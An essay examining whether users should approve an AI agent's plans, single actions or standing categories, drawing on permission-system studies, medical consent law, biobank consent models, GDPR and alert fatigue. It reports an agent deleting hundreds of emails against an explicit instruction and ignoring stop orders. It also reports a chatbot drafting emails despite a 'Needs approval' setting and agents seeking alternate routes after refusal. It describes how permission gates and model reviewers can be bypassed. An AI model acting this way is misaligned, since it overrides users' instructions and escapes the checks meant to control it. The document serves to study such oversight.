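# Should people approve an AI agent's plans, its individual actions or categories of action?

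## How agents ask for permission, and what a person can approve

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps on a person's behalf. An agent with access to a user's mailbox can send an email itself, whereas a chatbot that drafts one leaves the user to send it. With other tools, an agent can pay for things, change files or pass personal data to a company. Each use of a tool is an action (engineers say "tool call"), and one task can take dozens of them. Before starting, some agents write a plan, a list of the steps they will take, and show it to the user.

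Most agents stop at some point to ask the user to allow or refuse something, in a message called a permission prompt. A yes may cover one payment, everything in a plan, or every payment from now on. The unit of consent is what a single yes covers. Small units give the user something definite to judge but interrupt often, and people pay less attention as the prompts repeat, a decline known as approval fatigue. With large units, the user is interrupted less but has to agree to things that nobody can yet describe exactly.

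### Why some actions need permission

An agent can get much of its work wrong without doing harm. A flight search that finds nothing useful, for example, wastes a few seconds. OpenAI's help page *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists three reasons to look more closely at an action: it can affect another service, expose sensitive information, or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending an invitation, making a purchase and changing who can see a shared file.

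Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, arrived at a similar scheme after collecting 538 tools that agents can call. Yan labels each tool by what it does, by how sensitive the data is, and by whether the effect reaches other people, money or the physical world. Separate labels are useful because an action that seems harmless by one label is often risky by another. Reading a bank statement, for example, changes nothing but exposes financial data. For an experiment with ordinary users, Yan reduced the scheme to four categories covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

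The right answer also depends on whose data and money it is. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner, security researchers at the University of Washington, give the example of a product that blocks passport details from going to any website except a recognised airline's. That rule is too strict for a customer who wants to use a small specialist travel agency, and too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport number. Their survey is about systems that leave such choices to each user.

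### One trip, three ways of asking

In an invented example, a user tells an agent, "Book my conference trip for under $900, tell the organisers when I arrive, file the receipts." The agent needs about 30 actions. About 25 only look things up or affect the user's own files, such as reading the invitation, checking the calendar, comparing flights and saving receipts to a folder. The other five have outside effects: the agent pays the airline $430, pays a hotel $390, emails the organisers an arrival time, gives the airline the user's passport details, and cancels a hotel room that the user booked months ago for the same dates.

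The user never mentioned the old room. Cancelling it may be what the user wants, or it may be overreach (an action that goes beyond the task the user gave, even if meant to help).

| Unit of consent | What the user would be asked | How often | What is still unsettled after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "Pay this airline $430 for this return flight?" | Five times if the software asks only about outside effects, about 30 times if it asks about everything | All later actions |
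| Plan | "Book a flight and a hotel for under $900, give the airline your passport details, cancel the old room, email the organisers, file the receipts. Go ahead?" | Once, before work starts | Which flight, which hotel, the exact prices, the wording of the email |
| Category | "When a task involves spending money, should the agent go ahead, ask you, or never do it?" and the same for sending, deleting and private data | Four times, before this or any other task | Which tasks the answers will later apply to |

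The answers in the last row are standing rules: allow, ask or never, decided in advance for a whole category.

With action prompts, the user sees each price but no total. If the hotel cost $490, each payment would still look reasonable on its own, and only a user who remembered the airfare would notice that the trip had gone over $900. The plan shows the user the limit and the old room together before any money moves, though its prices are still guesses. An "allow" rule for spending lets both payments through without asking, and next month's too, unless the rule also includes a limit. An "ask" rule produces the same prompts as in the first row. In an intermediate arrangement, the agent stops at a checkpoint partway through so that the user can review the work so far and approve the work up to the next checkpoint.

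Products mix these units. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes an agent that works inside a web browser. In the older version of its side panel, a user in manual mode approves a plan that names the websites the agent will visit and the approach it will follow. The agent then works alone within that plan but still asks before it downloads a file or types sensitive information into a page. In the newer panel, manual mode has no plan. The agent asks before each action, and the user's answer can apply just once or to the whole website. Some actions are prohibited even if the user approves them, including purchases and the handling of sensitive identity data. Under these written rules, the agent could not finish the conference trip without leaving the payment pages to the user.

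### Telling an agent to ask, and making it stop

A user can also tell the agent to check first instead of relying on the settings. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave this instruction to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts about it. She had asked the agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

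Krebs on Security (2026) describes her screenshots, which show her ordering the agent by instant message to stop while it kept deleting. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She ran to the computer and killed the processes there. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that her post had close to 10 million views and that speakers at a major industry congress were discussing it about a week later.

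Yue's explanation is that the inbox was too big. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text in view, and when a long session fills that space, the software compresses the earlier part. In her account, this compression lost her instruction. She was not certain this was the whole explanation, because she had removed the agent's "be proactive" instructions beforehand and thought she might have missed one. Either way, the only safeguard against deletion was a written instruction that the agent had to keep in view and follow. Afterwards the agent apologised and reported that it had saved a hard rule to its memory to get explicit approval before acting. That rule may last longer than the original instruction, but it still depends on the agent following it.

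With a gate in the software, the agent's request to use a tool goes first to a separate program, which compares it with stored rules and then passes it on, blocks it, or holds it until the user answers. Yan, who cites the inbox incident as a reason for such gates, built one for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which agents find and call outside tools. If several rules match an action, the strictest applies, and if none match, the gate prompts the user. A gate set to hold deletions would have held the first one until Yue answered, even if her agent had completely forgotten her instruction.

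A gate can miss an action, such as a deletion, if the program doesn't recognise it. Yan's version used a language model to sort tools by their descriptions, and in a simulation of "never" rules it failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the blocked category. A gate also misses actions that the agent takes by a route the gate doesn't cover. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's chat mode asked before using a connected Gmail account, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, could open Gmail there without any permission setting applying, and they could find no way to set one.

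Some designs fall between the two. Claude Code, a programming agent, has a mode in which a second model checks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's manual, this model treats a remark such as "don't push" as a reason to block the matching action, a safeguard Yue didn't have. But the model looks for the remark in the conversation at each check, so compressing a long session can delete it, as happened in her case. The manual's recommended way to guarantee a block is a deny rule, which applies in every mode.

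Limiting what an agent can reach can also remove the need to ask the user. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions manual for ChatGPT's desktop app and its programming agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox from approval. The sandbox determines which files and network connections the agent can use, while approval determines when the agent pauses. Replacing a human reviewer with an automated one does not change the sandbox.

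### What researchers propose and what products do

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let users set permissions for agents, most of them academic proposals, and then tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They sort every system by three steps:

- **Specifying** is how users state what they want. They might pick from a menu, write a sentence such as "never share my passport outside an airline", or write a rule in code.
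- **Deriving** is how the system turns that statement into a rule it can apply. Some systems use the user's choice exactly as given. Others have a model translate the sentence, or guess the rule from the task without asking the user to state one.
- **Enforcing** is how the system checks actions against the rule while the agent works. Ordinary software can do it, or a model, or the user in person. In the weakest case nothing does, and the system relies on the agent to comply, as Yue did.

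The split is useful because an error at any step makes the result wrong, and the user sees only the first step. A passport rule can be clear to its author, but a model can translate it slightly wrong, and the system can then enforce the wrong version exactly.

The 21 academic systems are designed to require little effort from users, express rules in a precise formal language, and enforce them with the same result every time, but none fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which seems a strange gap in research on user control. The commercial agents generally did better at this. One exception was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, which kept access to a folder in old sessions, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app.

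The products generally offered a choice between two extremes, frequent prompts or review by a model that users could barely see or adjust. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to turn that off or to approve actions in advance. The Claude chatbot provided the clearest example of the other extreme. With the setting for creating email drafts on "Needs approval", it created a draft without asking, and the researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July. They could not see the cause because the product is closed. Creating a draft is a low-risk action, but the setting's name led users to expect a prompt. In Codex, automated review was a visible switch that was off by default, but turning it on applied it to every tool in the session.

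OpenAI had described much the same dilemma in its own product, Codex, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Before Codex got its automated reviewer in April 2026, users chose between a default mode with frequent approvals and a full-access mode with little oversight.

Several defaults have changed since the June tests, mostly so that agents ask fewer questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans would use the automated reviewer by default. An update of 22 October extended this to new sessions in most Claude apps from the following week. ChatGPT now approves low-risk actions in connected apps by itself unless another setting overrides this, and users can choose to be asked about everything or only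 about changes. Codex still asks the user by default, and automated review has to be switched on.

Claude Code now addresses part of Michael and Roesner's complaint, because automated review is a named mode that users can leave, and they can print the reviewer's default rules. This helps less when a person wants to know why the agent sent a particular email without asking first, since a model still decided that. It also affects the choice between approving plans, actions or categories in practice, because approving individual actions is no longer the default for many Claude users.

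### How to tell whether approval works

The experiments on permission repeatedly measure four things: the share of harmful or forbidden requests that people approve (the unsafe approval rate), the share of legitimate requests that they approve, the number of prompts, and the time the user spends.

An unsafe approval rate means little without the approval rate for legitimate prompts. Suppose the conference trip produces the five prompts from before, all for actions the user wants, and a sixth asking to send a passport scan to an unknown "visa service". A user who refuses all six and a user who refuses only the scan both have an unsafe approval rate of zero, but the first has also blocked five actions they wanted. Someone who approves 80% of all prompts without reading them will, on average, approve 80% of the harmful ones and 80% of the legitimate ones. The gap between the two rates shows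 the user's judgement. Yan reports both figures because a system could block more overreach simply by blocking more of everything.

The overall approval rate doesn't measure how carefully people review permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. That may well be true, but a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 3% of prompts were harmful.

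For legitimate actions, Yan measures the share of required actions that the agent carried out, whether a person approved them or a rule allowed them. This allows a comparison between standing rules and action prompts, because an "allow" rule may leave no prompt to count. For the same reason, time is a better measure of burden than the number of prompts. Yan's total includes the time spent setting four rules before the first task begins. Reading one plan properly could also easily take longer than tapping "allow" five times.

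Studies define unsafe actions differently. Anthropic showed testers a clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. In Yan's study, the forbidden actions were those outside the assigned task, including buying a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass. A person who approves the lounge pass has let the agent exceed its task, but may still have made a good purchase. The two studies' unsafe approval rates therefore measure different failures, and a higher rate in Yan's would not by itself show that its participants were more careless.

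## What a yes covers: consent in ethics, medicine and data protection

Whether the $25 lounge pass in Yan's experiment was overreach depends on what the user had agreed to by setting the task. Doctors and lawyers have argued over a similar question for more than a century, because a patient also agrees once to a treatment that other people then carry out in many steps.

### When a yes counts

On the standard account of informed consent in medicine, the doctor discloses what the patient needs to know, the patient understands it, nobody forces or tricks the patient into agreeing, and the patient authorises the procedure. Authorising can mean signing a form or, for a blood test, holding out an arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* adds that the patient must be capable of making the decision.

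A valid yes removes one objection to one act. A surgeon who cuts into someone without permission commits an assault. Permission makes the same cut acceptable, but all the surgeon's other obligations stay in place. Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, treat consent as a waiver by which people set aside obligations in controlled and specific ways. Similarly, a user who approves a $430 payment to an airline gives up an objection to that payment but has not agreed to a seat upgrade.

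Some philosophers hold that a patient's consent is void if the patient doesn't understand what they are agreeing to. Others think that a patient who was given a clear explanation and a fair chance to take it in has consented, even if they didn't bother to listen. On the second view, many careless clicks on permission prompts would count as consent. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should at least try to explain again, however good the first explanation was. If Anthropic is right that many of its users click without reading, it is in roughly the same position as that doctor.

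How much to disclose is also disputed, and courts have used three standards. Doctors may have to tell patients what their profession usually discloses, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. For the flight, the first standard might require only the price and dates. The second would also require the agent to say that the ticket is non-refundable, because a reasonable traveller would want to know. The third would require it to mention a change of planes in a city where this user once missed a connection, but the agent could do so only if it knew about the missed connection.

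Consent must be voluntary. Agents don't usually threaten anyone, but some philosophers think consent is not voluntary enough either when the offer itself unfairly reduces a person's options. An agent can reduce a user's options through the order in which it works. If it buys a non-refundable flight before asking about a $490 hotel, the user can still refuse, but giving up the trip now means losing $430.

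Few people would insist on all of this for every small act. Nurses, for example, take blood without a formal consent procedure. The case for a demanding procedure is stronger when the risk is greater, or when the practitioner has a conflict of interest or works unsupervised. By that measure, an agent would need almost no consent procedure to look up train times but a fairly demanding one to send a passport number.

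### Agreeing to a description

Patients consent to an operation as it is described to them. In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that their consent does not automatically extend to anything outside that description. A person who hasn't noticed that A logically includes B can agree to A without agreeing to B.

O'Neill's example comes from Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. Some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue and later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill concludes that "as a point of logic the parents were right," although the hospital's defenders could say that the permission covered organs because organs are made of tissue.

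An earlier paper, *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (O'Neill, 2001), applies the argument to a proposal's logical implications, its consequences and its more specific details. The plan for the conference trip leaves out something of each kind. Booking a hotel implies giving a hotel company the user's name. Cancelling the old room may cost the user a deposit. "Email the organisers" leaves the wording open, so the agent might explain a late arrival by mentioning a medical appointment it found in the calendar. Someone who approved the plan could honestly say they never agreed to that disclosure.

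Taken strictly, the argument rules out too much. If a yes covered only what was described, approving a plan would authorise almost nothing, because every step has details that the plan leaves out. Approving single actions would authorise little more. "Pay this airline $430 for this return flight?" doesn't mention the baggage rules or that the airline may store the card number. Smaller units of consent leave fewer gaps, but no description can cover every detail.

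O'Neill accepts this and calls the search for perfect specificity hopeless. Long forms full of separate permissions may reassure administrators, she writes, but they backfire once people treat them as boxes to tick. She would give patients a small amount of accurate information, easy ways to get more, and easy ways to change their minds. A permission prompt could similarly show one plain line that opens to reveal the fare rules. That helps users who suspect something is missing, but not those who have no idea that the agent has read their calendar.

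### What the user left unsaid

An agent still needs a way to decide whether a yes covers an unmentioned step. In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) looks for a principle that would settle this for consent between people, and the case of the old hotel room is a good test of such a principle. Suppose the agent has shown no plan and has only the user's opening request when it finds a second room booked for the same nights.

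One answer is that consent covers whatever the person meant to permit. The agent then may not cancel the old room, because the user hadn't thought about it. This answer is weak because nobody else can see what a person meant. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of a host who pictures a golden retriever when telling a friend to bring their dog, but the friend owns a Labrador. The host seems to have agreed to the Labrador, even if they privately wanted no Labradors in the house. A second answer also requires the other person to have understood what the speaker meant to permit, but the private intention is still necessary.

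On Dougherty's account, an act falls within someone's consent if the evidence sufficiently supports the reading that they meant to include it. This evidence includes what is already available and what the other person had a duty to find out, for instance by asking. How much evidence is enough depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding. A request also counts as consent on this account, so the user's first sentence to the agent already permits a good deal, including paying the airline, since booking a flight normally involves paying for it.

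The agent should, however, ask before cancelling the old room. Two rooms for the same nights look like a mistake, but the user may have booked the first one for a colleague. Cancelling may be irreversible, and asking takes one message. If the agent cancels without asking, it has gone beyond what the user permitted, even if the double booking was a mistake.

Ichikawa (2022) finds that last result strange. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* describes a patient who agrees to a biopsy in faltering English. On Dougherty's principle, the patient has not yet consented, because the doctor has too little evidence that they understood. If the doctor then checks how well the patient knows medical terms and finds that they did understand, the patient then counts as having consented, although they have done nothing in the meantime. Ichikawa would say that the patient consented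 from the start, and that a doctor who went ahead without checking would be guilty of carelessness, not assault.

Both philosophers would tell the agent to ask, but they differ on what the user could complain about if it didn't. If the user did want the old room gone, they could complain on Ichikawa's view that the agent was reckless, and on Dougherty's view that it also acted without permission.

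Woodard's objection is more practical. To apply the principle, someone has to weigh conventions, past dealings, the person's character and the burden of asking, and the two sides of a dispute will probably weigh them differently. This is a problem for agents. A language model can attempt the judgement, but the user can't predict the result. A software gate applies a fixed rule, so it is predictable but can't take the colleague into account.

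### When the surgeon finds something else

Courts have dealt with the same problem in surgery. Consent to an operation covers its ordinary steps, so surgeons don't ask the patient about each incision and stitch. Disputes arise when a surgeon finds something unexpected while the patient is unconscious.

In an English case from the 1890s, Dr Cullingworth removed both of a patient's ovaries when only one had been known to be diseased. She sued, and he argued that the second removal was necessary and that she had left the operation in his hands. *Patients' Consent to Operations*, a medical article of 1896, congratulated him on winning but acknowledged that the patient had strongly objected to the idea.

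Later courts were less willing to accept that defence. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a patient had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon decided that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. He did it skilfully, but Minnesota's supreme court held that he had needed her consent.

Two Canadian cases show when the exception applies. In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a diseased testicle and removed it. The court sided with him because the removal protected the patient's health, and possibly his life, and waiting would have been unreasonable. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a doctor performing a caesarean section found tumours in the wall of the womb and tied the patient's fallopian tubes to spare her the dangers of another pregnancy. The patient won her case because the danger was real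 but not immediate, and the doctor could have waited to ask her when she woke up.

An agent can rarely use a surgeon's excuse that there was an emergency and no way to ask, because its user is usually awake and reachable by phone. On the conference trip, the nearest thing to an emergency could be a free cancellation period that ends at midnight while the user is on a plane, and that would put a deposit at risk, not a life. An agent that cancels the old room because the agent is already on the hotel's website is acting for convenience, like the doctor in *Murray*.

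The medical exception applies only in emergencies in which nobody knows what the patient wants. If the patient has clearly refused beforehand, the surgeon has to respect that. A refusal has to meet a much lower standard than consent does, and *Contentment is not consent* explains that an objection counts even when the person could not have given valid consent. The same asymmetry would make "never" the easiest standing rule to justify. If a user hurriedly blocks all deletions without a clear idea of what the agent might delete, the refusal still counts, but if they allow all deletions in the same state of mind, their permission is much weaker.

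Bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving a doctor general permission to do whatever seems best. A user who turns on an agent's full-access mode gives similar permission. Bioethicists find it easier to accept a patient who says "decide for me unless I ask to take over again." Unlike an anaesthetised patient, a user can take over again, provided the agent stops when told to.

### Five ways of asking a donor

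Biobanks store blood, tissue and health data for research. They need consent that lasts for years and covers studies nobody has thought of yet, much as a standing rule covers tasks the user hasn't yet set. Five ways of asking for it are in use or under discussion.

| Model | What the donor decides at the start | What happens when a new study comes along |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Whether one named study may use the sample | The researchers ask the donor again |
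| Tiered | Which kinds of research may use it, such as cancer research only | The study goes ahead if it belongs to a kind the donor chose |
| Broad | Whether future research of a described type may use it, under the biobank's rules | The biobank decides, usually with an ethics committee |
| Dynamic | Initial preferences, which the donor can change online at any time | The donor gets a request or an update, depending on those preferences |
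| Meta | How to handle each type of data or research: ask, allow or refuse | Software applies the donor's earlier answer |

Specific consent is the traditional standard in medical research, and its main drawback for biobanks is the cost of finding and contacting every donor for every study. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, add that people who are asked too often start to consent out of habit, and that habitual consent no longer protects them.

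Broad consent remains the international default, according to *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026). Critics question whether donors can give informed consent to studies that don't exist yet. The same review describes a recent controversy over UK Biobank, whose data had reached research connected with insurance and embryo screening, uses very unlike the medical treatments donors had been led to expect. Broad consent is defensible because an ethics committee examines each study on the donors' behalf, but no such committee examines what an agent does under an "allow" rule.

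Tiered consent limits permission to the areas the donor picks. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* gives the example of a donor who allows all future cancer research and nothing else. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* objects that donors have to learn about all the options before they begin, and that researchers then have to track who chose what.

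In *Dynamic consent* (2014), Kaye, Whitley and colleagues describe a system that gives donors an online account where they can agree to new studies, set preferences for different kinds of research and change their answers later. The software attaches these preferences to the data in encrypted form, so anyone who receives the data also receives its conditions. Critics expect donors to tire of the requests, but Kaye and colleagues reply that donors can use the same account to give broad consent and not be contacted again.

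In *Dynamic consent*, Bruns and Winkler (2024) respond that if donors can opt for broad consent, dynamic consent is just a better tool for collecting the older kinds of consent. If they can't, Bruns and Winkler argue, the system forces questions on people who would happily have given general consent, which conflicts with the aim of respecting their choices. They see more merit in keeping broad consent and using the software to tell donors about studies, so that anyone who dislikes one can withdraw.

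Notice with a right to withdraw suits biobank research because data can be stored for years, and a donor who withdraws can still keep it out of later studies. The equivalent for an agent would be an activity feed with a stop button instead of prompts. This would suit filing receipts, but it suits payments badly because the money has gone by the time the user reads the notice.

Meta consent most resembles an agent's standing rules. In Ploug and Holm's smartphone app, people chose one of four answers for each type of data and research: always ask, ask rarely, always allow or never allow. "Ask rarely" meant agreeing to broad categories of research instead of single projects. The app then estimated how many requests these choices would bring and how far they would limit research. In the full model, people could change their answers at any time and would get regular reminders to review them.

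Bruns and Winkler object that meta consent can't cure the faults of broad consent if it still offers broad consent as an option. Ploug and Holm hold that general information about future research is enough for people who want no more, and that everyone else can choose "always ask." This seems right for agents too, but a user who chooses "always allow" for spending needs to know at least what kinds of things the agent buys and how much it could spend.

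### What donors choose

For *Understanding the Public’s Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (2016), De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,599 Americans about five consent policies. Open-ended "blanket" consent was unacceptable to 44% of them, and being asked about every study to 43%. Asked to name the worst policy, 38% chose blanket consent and 45% chose study-by-study consent. The other three policies modified blanket consent by adding a warning about moral concerns, a right to withdraw after seeing current projects, or a list of research types that donors could exclude. No more than 7% called any one of these the worst, though between 28% and 35% still found each one unacceptable.

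The wording may have pushed people away from the study-by-study option, because its description mentioned that donors might tire of repeated contact and that many studies would become impossible. But the softened policies came with drawbacks too, and hardly anyone ranked them last.

The Danish app let people give different answers for different cases. Of 1,000 people invited, 221 completed it. For public research, 45% chose "always allow" and 30% chose "always ask." For private commercial research, the figures were 15% and 62%. No more than about 4% refused outright for any type of data or research. Half of the users finished within about four and a half minutes, including a short questionnaire. This minority was somewhat better educated than Danes in general, so others may find the app harder. The study measured only whether people felt they understood the choices.

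Other surveys found different preferences. *Lessons from HeLa Cells* describes an Iowa telephone survey in which broad consent was the most common preference, at 41%. *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples* reports that 23 of 34 interviewees in Malawi and South Africa preferred broad or tiered consent to specific consent. Bruns and Winkler cite a group of German cancer patients, most of whom also preferred broad consent. *Genes, cells, and biobanks* concludes from the research up to 2017 that the public has no agreed view.

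Outsiders judge consent to be more valid when the person giving it has received more detailed information. In an experiment in *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, people judged whether a woman had validly consented to donating her eggs for research. Her consent averaged 6.5 on a seven-point scale when she had received specific information, 5.8 when the information was broad and 4.9 when she had received none. Participants in both the specific-information and broad-information groups agreed that the consent was valid.

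For agents, the most useful finding is the gap between public and commercial research. Many of the same people want to be asked about one but not the other, so a single approval setting for everything will annoy them either way. The surveys can't show how strict people would be with an agent because, unlike a biobank, an agent could empty someone's bank account or send 30 requests in an afternoon.

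### Specific and granular consent in European law

In European data protection law, the unit of consent is the purpose for which data is used. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Three of the regulation's recitals, the numbered explanatory notes at its start, concern how much a single consent covers.

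Under recital 32, one consent can cover any number of operations if they all serve the same purpose or purposes. A company with several purposes needs consent for all of them. It can't simply bundle these together, because under recital 43 the law presumes that consent was not free if people can't agree to different operations separately where that would be appropriate. Lawyers call this requirement granularity.

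The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, describes in its 2020 guidelines on consent a retailer that uses a single request to ask customers to accept marketing emails and to let it share their details with other companies in its group. The single yes is invalid because these are two purposes.

For the conference trip, this would let one yes cover every step in which the agent uses passport details to book the flight. Keeping the passport number for future trips would be a separate purpose. Agents easily mix the two purposes, because they are more useful when they remember things. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, warns that as an agent's memory grows, the data in it drifts from the purpose the agent collected it for.

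Pressing "allow" in an agent is not always consent in this legal sense, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. An airline that needs passport details to carry a passenger, for example, will normally rely on its contract or a legal duty. Where a service does ask for consent electronically, recital 32 says the request must not disrupt the service unnecessarily. Many cookie banners seem to fail this standard.

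Recital 33 makes a partial exception for scientists, who often can't name every purpose when they collect data. People may consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the work meets recognised ethical standards. Ireland's health research rules, which *Data is the new oil* discusses, also allow explicit consent to research in a particular area or a related one.

The Board reads this exception narrowly. Where researchers can't fully specify their purposes, it suggests asking people to agree to the general aim and the stages already known, then asking again before each later stage. This is very close to a checkpoint. An agent planning a trip could first ask for approval of the search and a budget, then ask again once it has found a specific flight and hotel. Ordinary companies don't get the exception, so an "allow" rule for "sharing my data when useful" would probably be too vague to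 count as consent under the GDPR.

### Changing one's mind halfway through

O'Neill values the right to withdraw consent because people who know they can change their minds also know that nobody is forcing them. She adds that withdrawing can't undo a completed operation, such as the removal of an appendix. Similarly, the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting, but whatever the company lawfully did beforehand stays lawful.

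*Consent as a compositional act* says that consent models hardly mention revocation. Michael and Roesner found a similar gap in academic permission systems for agents.

Suppose the user calls off the conference trip when the agent is halfway through arranging it. The agent has paid the airline, handed over the passport details and cancelled the old room. It hasn't yet paid for the new hotel or written to the organisers.

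A user who has been approving single actions can withdraw consent by refusing the next prompt. Each earlier approval covered only an action that has already happened, so there is no remaining permission to revoke. Whether the user can recover money already spent on a flight depends on whether the airline gives refunds.

Withdrawing approval from a plan is messier. If the user stops the agent when only the hotel and the email remain, they have a flight and nowhere to sleep. A user who only wanted to pause the agent is then worse off than if it had finished or never started. The order of the steps makes a large difference. If the agent kept the old room until the new hotel had confirmed, the user would have a bed whenever they pressed stop.

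Letting users remove one step without rejecting the rest also helps. Kaye and colleagues make this argument for biobanks, where donors who dislike a single study often have to choose between accepting it and leaving altogether. They expect fewer donors would leave if they could refuse just that study.

With a standing rule, changing "allow" to "never" stops later payments in every task. Whether it also stops the current task depends on the software. A gate that checks the rule before each action will block the hotel payment, while an agent that read the settings once at the start may carry on. A similar problem occurred in Claude Cowork, where old sessions kept their access to a folder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be unable to sign away some rights to withdraw consent, even voluntarily. If that applies here, a standing rule that the user can't switch off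 would be hard to defend, even if they chose it freely.

None of this recovers data that has already been sent. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table, and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address. If the agent has passed part of the work to a second agent, the second may also continue as though it still had permission. Kaye and colleagues' method of attaching conditions to the data could help where recipients have agreed to respect them, as a biobank's research partners might. The restaurant has made no such agreement, so the user's only real chance to protect the address was before the agent sent it.

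## Approving each action, and how attention wears off

Approving actions one at a time lets the user step in before the agent sends an address or makes a payment. When the agent proposes an action, the software shows a permission prompt and pauses work until the user answers. Approval covers only that action, and if the user refuses, the agent has to continue without it, try something else or give up.

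An approval prompt can include facts that a plan leaves open, such as the airline, the date and the $430 fare. Refusing is also simple, because it rejects one step and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. The prompt may also be the only time anyone checks the action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with programming agents, found that only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

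Refusing an action, like approving one, settles only that action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route when a user refuses permission. If someone won't let the agent upload a passport scan to a website, the agent may then ask to email the scan to the site instead.

Approving each action interrupts people every time the agent acts. Anthropic estimates that programmers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. People stop reading the prompts, which is a more serious problem than the lost time. At ten seconds each, 100 prompts would take about 17 minutes, which many people could tolerate.

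### Why familiar prompts stop registering

Most people who install software have clicked "I accept" on licence agreements without reading them. To study how this habit affects responses to other requests, Böhme and Köpsell (2010, *Trained to accept?*) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in 12 versions, varying features such as the politeness of the request and the button text. The more a version looked like a licence agreement, the more people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that pointed to a free choice lowered acceptance, although social psychology had suggested they would raise it.

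Böhme and Köpsell used how long people took, and whether they opened the online help, to separate considered answers from automatic ones. In their view, licence agreements had probably trained people to accept blindly. The participants used a privacy tool, so they presumably cared about privacy more than most people. Other software may therefore have already trained people to accept blindly before they see an agent's first prompt.

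Psychologists use the term habituation for a response that weakens as a stimulus is repeated. The brain compares what it sees with a memory of earlier examples, and if the two are similar enough it relies on the memory. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, studied this by scanning the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 160 images of security warnings, mixed with ordinary software screens, and rated how severe each warning was. Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell as a warning was repeated. Participants' eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Their attention only partly recovered overnight.

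People don't normally see warnings while lying in a scanner, so the same researchers also ran a three-week field experiment. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday on their own phones. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They used a quiz to check that the students knew the four permissions, and warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

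The 102 students who took part for long enough saw 7,248 of these warnings, a little under five a day each. At the start they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%. The store kept changing the warning's appearance for a second group, which still rejected 76%.

The students still remembered the rule and cared about it. In a closing survey, they rated their concern about the four permissions at 6 out of 7. More than a third of the requests were risky, and turning one down only meant picking another app. Someone supervising an agent may face far more prompts, with far fewer dangerous ones among them, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

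### Repetition or overload

Clinicians have had this problem for longer. Prescribing software interrupts them with alerts about drug interactions and reminders about vaccines or tests, and they can follow or dismiss each one. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and accepted about a fifth of them, and received about 1,000 drug alerts and accepted almost none.

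Ancker and colleagues studied whether clinicians ignore alerts because they see the same one repeatedly or because they get too many useless ones. If repetition were the cause, clinicians should follow a new reminder often at first and then less often over time. That happened with only one of six new reminders, which was for flu vaccination, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

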